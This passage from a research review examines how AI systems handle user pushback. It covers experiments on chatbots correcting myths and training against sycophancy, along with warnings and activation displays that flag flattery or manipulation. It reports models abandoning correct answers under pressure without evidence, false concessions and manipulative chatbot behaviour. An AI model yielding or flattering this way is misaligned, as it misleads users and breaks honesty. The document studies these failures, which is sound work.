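A third of the participants then discussed that myth for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose prompt included their reasons for believing it and instructions to challenge the belief with evidence. Another third read a textbook-style passage of similar length about the same myth. The rest chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

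Average belief in the myth was 50.7 after the challenging conversation, 61.5 after the passage and 85.9 after the unrelated chat. The table includes only people who completed every later survey, so its figures differ slightly.

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that challenged the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
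| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

In the table, the AI's lead over the passage is between 9 and 10 points both immediately afterwards and two months later. The lead was statistically significant immediately afterwards and at ten days, but not at two months. Corbett and Tangen describe the AI and the passage as converging, but the loss of significance is poor evidence that the advantage disappeared.

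The lead over the unrelated chat shrank from 33 points to 18, mostly because ratings fell in the unrelated-chat group, which had received no correction. The researchers had selected each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower when people rate the same thing again.

An average near 50 also means that many people still believed the myth. The conversation didn't reduce belief in the other 15 myths any more than the passage or the unrelated chat did. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly reports in its full title that such dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills". The user in the seasons example might accept that Earth's tilt causes the seasons but be no better at spotting their next mistake.

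The textbook passage may have been a weak comparison because it addressed the myth indirectly. An explicit refutation might have come closer to the AI's results.

Being contradicted didn't seem to put people off. People whose AI had challenged them trusted generative AI no less than those who had chatted about pets or similar topics, and they found the conversation at least as engaging. But the trust question was about generative AI in general, so people could have disliked this chatbot without lowering their rating. Unlike the seasons user, they also hadn't started by disputing a correct answer.

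The facts probably accounted for most of the effect. Corbett and Tangen cite experiments by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories, in which an AI told to persuade people without facts or rational arguments had no effect on their beliefs. An AI that supplied facts without trying to persuade still reduced belief in the theories.

### Asking for evidence and admitting doubt

Everyone in the psychology experiment had to write down their reasons, including the unrelated-chat group, whose belief barely changed at first. Asking people to explain their beliefs therefore seems to do little unless someone responds to their reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* attributes the success of the earlier conspiracy conversations to the AI acknowledging people's own arguments and then responding with facts that undermined them.

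For the seasons user, the question could reveal which fact would help. Someone who thinks the Earth is nearest the Sun in June needs to know that this happens in January. Someone reasoning from the warmth of a fire may already know the date and need to hear about Australia's opposite seasons instead. The question is also useful when the user is right, because they can then offer evidence the assistant lacks. But a user who leaves without answering may take the question as a sign that the assistant has doubts.

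Admitting doubt has a clearer drawback. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on language models, while statements of uncertainty could make them rely less. Hedging also weakened the AI's influence in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Saying "I could be mistaken about the tilt" would needlessly weaken a correct explanation. The version in the table limits the doubt to a side question, though a user looking for support might still seize on it.

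### What contradiction costs

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found a trade-off between changing people's minds and keeping their trust. They had 83 people, mostly in their twenties, talk with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth can help protect the environment. The chatbot opposed whatever they argued, supported it, or gave an argument for each side.

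| Chatbot | People who changed their stance | Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the user | 59% | 4.56 |
| Supported the user | 33% | 5.17 |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 5.49 |

People trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than the supportive chatbot or the one that gave both sides. Those who used the opposing chatbot changed their stance significantly more often than those whose chatbot gave both sides, but not significantly more often than those who used the supportive chatbot. Moving from a clear opinion to no clear opinion also counted as a change, so the 59% rate of change doesn't mean that most people adopted the opposite view.

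The question had no right answer and the chatbot had been instructed to disagree, both of which could have made its opposition look arbitrary. Three of the 27 people who used it called it pushy or rigid, yet two complained that it changed its opinions. One thought it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". This is a single comment about a matter of opinion, but it is a rare record of someone reacting to a chatbot that gave way.

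Disagreement may reduce trust more when it comes from an apparent ally. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people trusted AI less after a chatbot from their own political side disagreed with them than after one from their side agreed. This analysis was not planned in advance. An assistant that has agreed with a user for weeks could similarly lose some trust the first time it disagrees.

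An assistant can reduce some of these drawbacks through its wording. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them either directly, with statements like "You should not buy a new larger television", or politely, by suggesting an alternative or asking whether they had considered one.

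| Average rating (scale from 1 to 7) | Direct | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 |

The polite messages did better on all three measures, though some people found them dull and they still scored below the midpoint for persuasiveness. In a third version, the chatbot appeared to reveal its disapproval by accident and then softened it. That made people about as angry as the direct version did, so backing away from a blunt remark didn't seem to undo the irritation.

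The messages corrected people's plans rather than their beliefs, and people may resent an order such as "You should not" more than a statement about the Earth's orbit. The published examples also suggest that polite messages were more likely to include a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables could be healthier, so some of the benefit of politeness may have come from the reasons.

A polite correction also has to be clear enough for the user to notice. If the assistant only asks "Have you considered the tilt?", the user who asked about the seasons could think that both explanations are acceptable. Similarly, people in Cheng and colleagues' study often took neutral replies as approval.

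Naveed and Fain's firm persona was also curt, so its lower ratings don't show that users would rate a friendly reply lower for being firm about the facts. In the best-supported reply to the seasons user, the assistant acknowledges that Earth's distance from the sun varies, says plainly that this doesn't cause the seasons, and offers the Australian summer as a test.

### Why never yielding is no solution

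A developer could eliminate false concessions by training an assistant never to change its answer. It would then also keep its mistakes, even when a user proved it wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* defines two behaviours that developers need to separate:

- **Unsupported yielding:** the model answers correctly on its own, then switches to a wrong answer when the user pushes back without new information.
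- **Rational updating:** the model answers wrongly on its own, then switches to the right answer when it receives relevant evidence.

The researchers measured unsupported yielding and rational updating in four small open models, using questions about misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic. Training the models to resist pressure reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 it also damaged rational updating. In the worst example, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsupported yielding on fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of accepting good evidence fell by 53.7 points.

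Training a model to accept evidence can also make it more likely to give in without evidence. On arithmetic, this training raised Llama 3.1's rate of rational updating by 15 points and its rate of unsupported yielding by 11.7 points. Training models both to accept evidence and to resist pressure helped, but the two behaviours still failed to improve together in seven of the 16 combinations. The two goals don't always conflict, however, since training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure improved both behaviours on obscure facts.

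Before any extra training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the user presented a reference note as a personal claim than when it appeared simply as a note. A user with good evidence may therefore do better to paste in the source than to paraphrase it.

The seasons objection falls between the two definitions. The user gives a reason rather than just insisting, but the reason is false for anyone in the northern hemisphere. An assistant that learned to resist pressure alone but accept anything that looks like evidence could still give in. To avoid this, the assistant has to check whether the reason is true and whether it supports the user's conclusion.

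Larger models show signs of the same conflict. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared how often Claude models adopted a suggested answer that differed from their own. Half of the suggestions were right.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a suggestion from a source described as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it gave a reliable source only slightly more weight than a user's unsupported claim. Some of its resistance to users therefore seems to be a general tendency to keep its answer. Instructions to avoid sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users.

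Even a challenge with no evidence can be useful if it prompts the assistant to recheck its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could reply in full, it gave up 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 72%. When Lee cut its replies short, it corrected only 12.3% of its errors, and its accuracy fell slightly.

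Lee gives a rule for when such challenges help. If a model's first answers are right with probability *a*, and it corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, challenging every answer improves accuracy when

a < c / (c + k)

Giving in to challenges can lower accuracy much more when an assistant's first answers are mostly right. Suppose 96% of its first answers are right, as in the factual part of Alnasser and colleagues' survey, and that it corrects half of its errors when challenged. Its accuracy will improve only if it abandons fewer than about 2% of its right answers. Real users presumably dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, so their challenges would be more useful than this calculation suggests.

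Some training methods do better than simply teaching models to resist sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on questions they had answered wrongly, with a simulated user who tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained to reason about what they were unsure of accepted 64.8% to 79.6%, and still resisted sycophancy well. The simulated user gave no evidence, though, so rejecting the suggestion could be reasonable.

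### Warnings tested on people

Developers could also warn users when an assistant gives in to a correction, for instance by marking an answer that changed without new evidence. No published study appears to have tested how people respond to such a mark, but several have tested related warnings.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension with 45 regular chatbot users. The extension flagged possible problems, including flattery and sycophancy. It recorded their chats silently for a week, then showed its flags for another week. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed it had made them more aware of potential harms, and 21 said it had made flattery or sycophancy more visible.

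Awareness didn't clearly change what people did. After the second week, they reported checking sources, comparing models and taking similar precautions less often than they had reported after the first. The two surveys asked about different periods, so the flags may not have caused the drop. But some people came to treat the extension as a safety net, and one felt more comfortable trusting replies that it hadn't flagged. A false concession that such a tool failed to flag might seem more trustworthy than it would without the tool.

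*AI Watchdog* (2026) found almost the opposite. Warnings that appeared when a chatbot behaved manipulatively made people less likely to comply, but no better at recognising the manipulation. Requiring people to write a response to the warning had no detectable further benefit. Recognising a bad influence and resisting it are evidently separate outcomes, so a study that measures only one can give the wrong impression of how well a warning works.

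Another approach is to show users what is happening inside the model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a display of six traits, including sycophancy, based on the model's internal activity just before each reply. In a trial with 246 people, the display helped them predict and judge a chatbot's behaviour and made them less overconfident in their predictions. A version that updated at every turn worked better than a fixed one, which is promising for false concessions because they happen partway through a conversation. However, the trial did not test whether people believed the chatbot's false claims.

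General warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested one that people read before talking to an AI that tried to change their views, and the warning helped them resist. But the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not reliably weaken the influence of a chatbot that took people's side in a conflict. People may find it easier to use a warning against an AI that challenges them than against one that agrees with them. If so, a general warning could make the seasons user more likely to reject the correct explanation but do little to protect them from a false concession.

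A mark on the changed answer would be more selective, because it would cast doubt only on the reply that accepted the mistaken correction. It could also prompt the user to reconsider the explanation they had dismissed. Users might still conclude that neither answer is reliable. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), seeing ChatGPT change its answers was one reason people became less confident. Some loss of confidence would be an improvement for the user who is too sure that distance from the sun causes the seasons.
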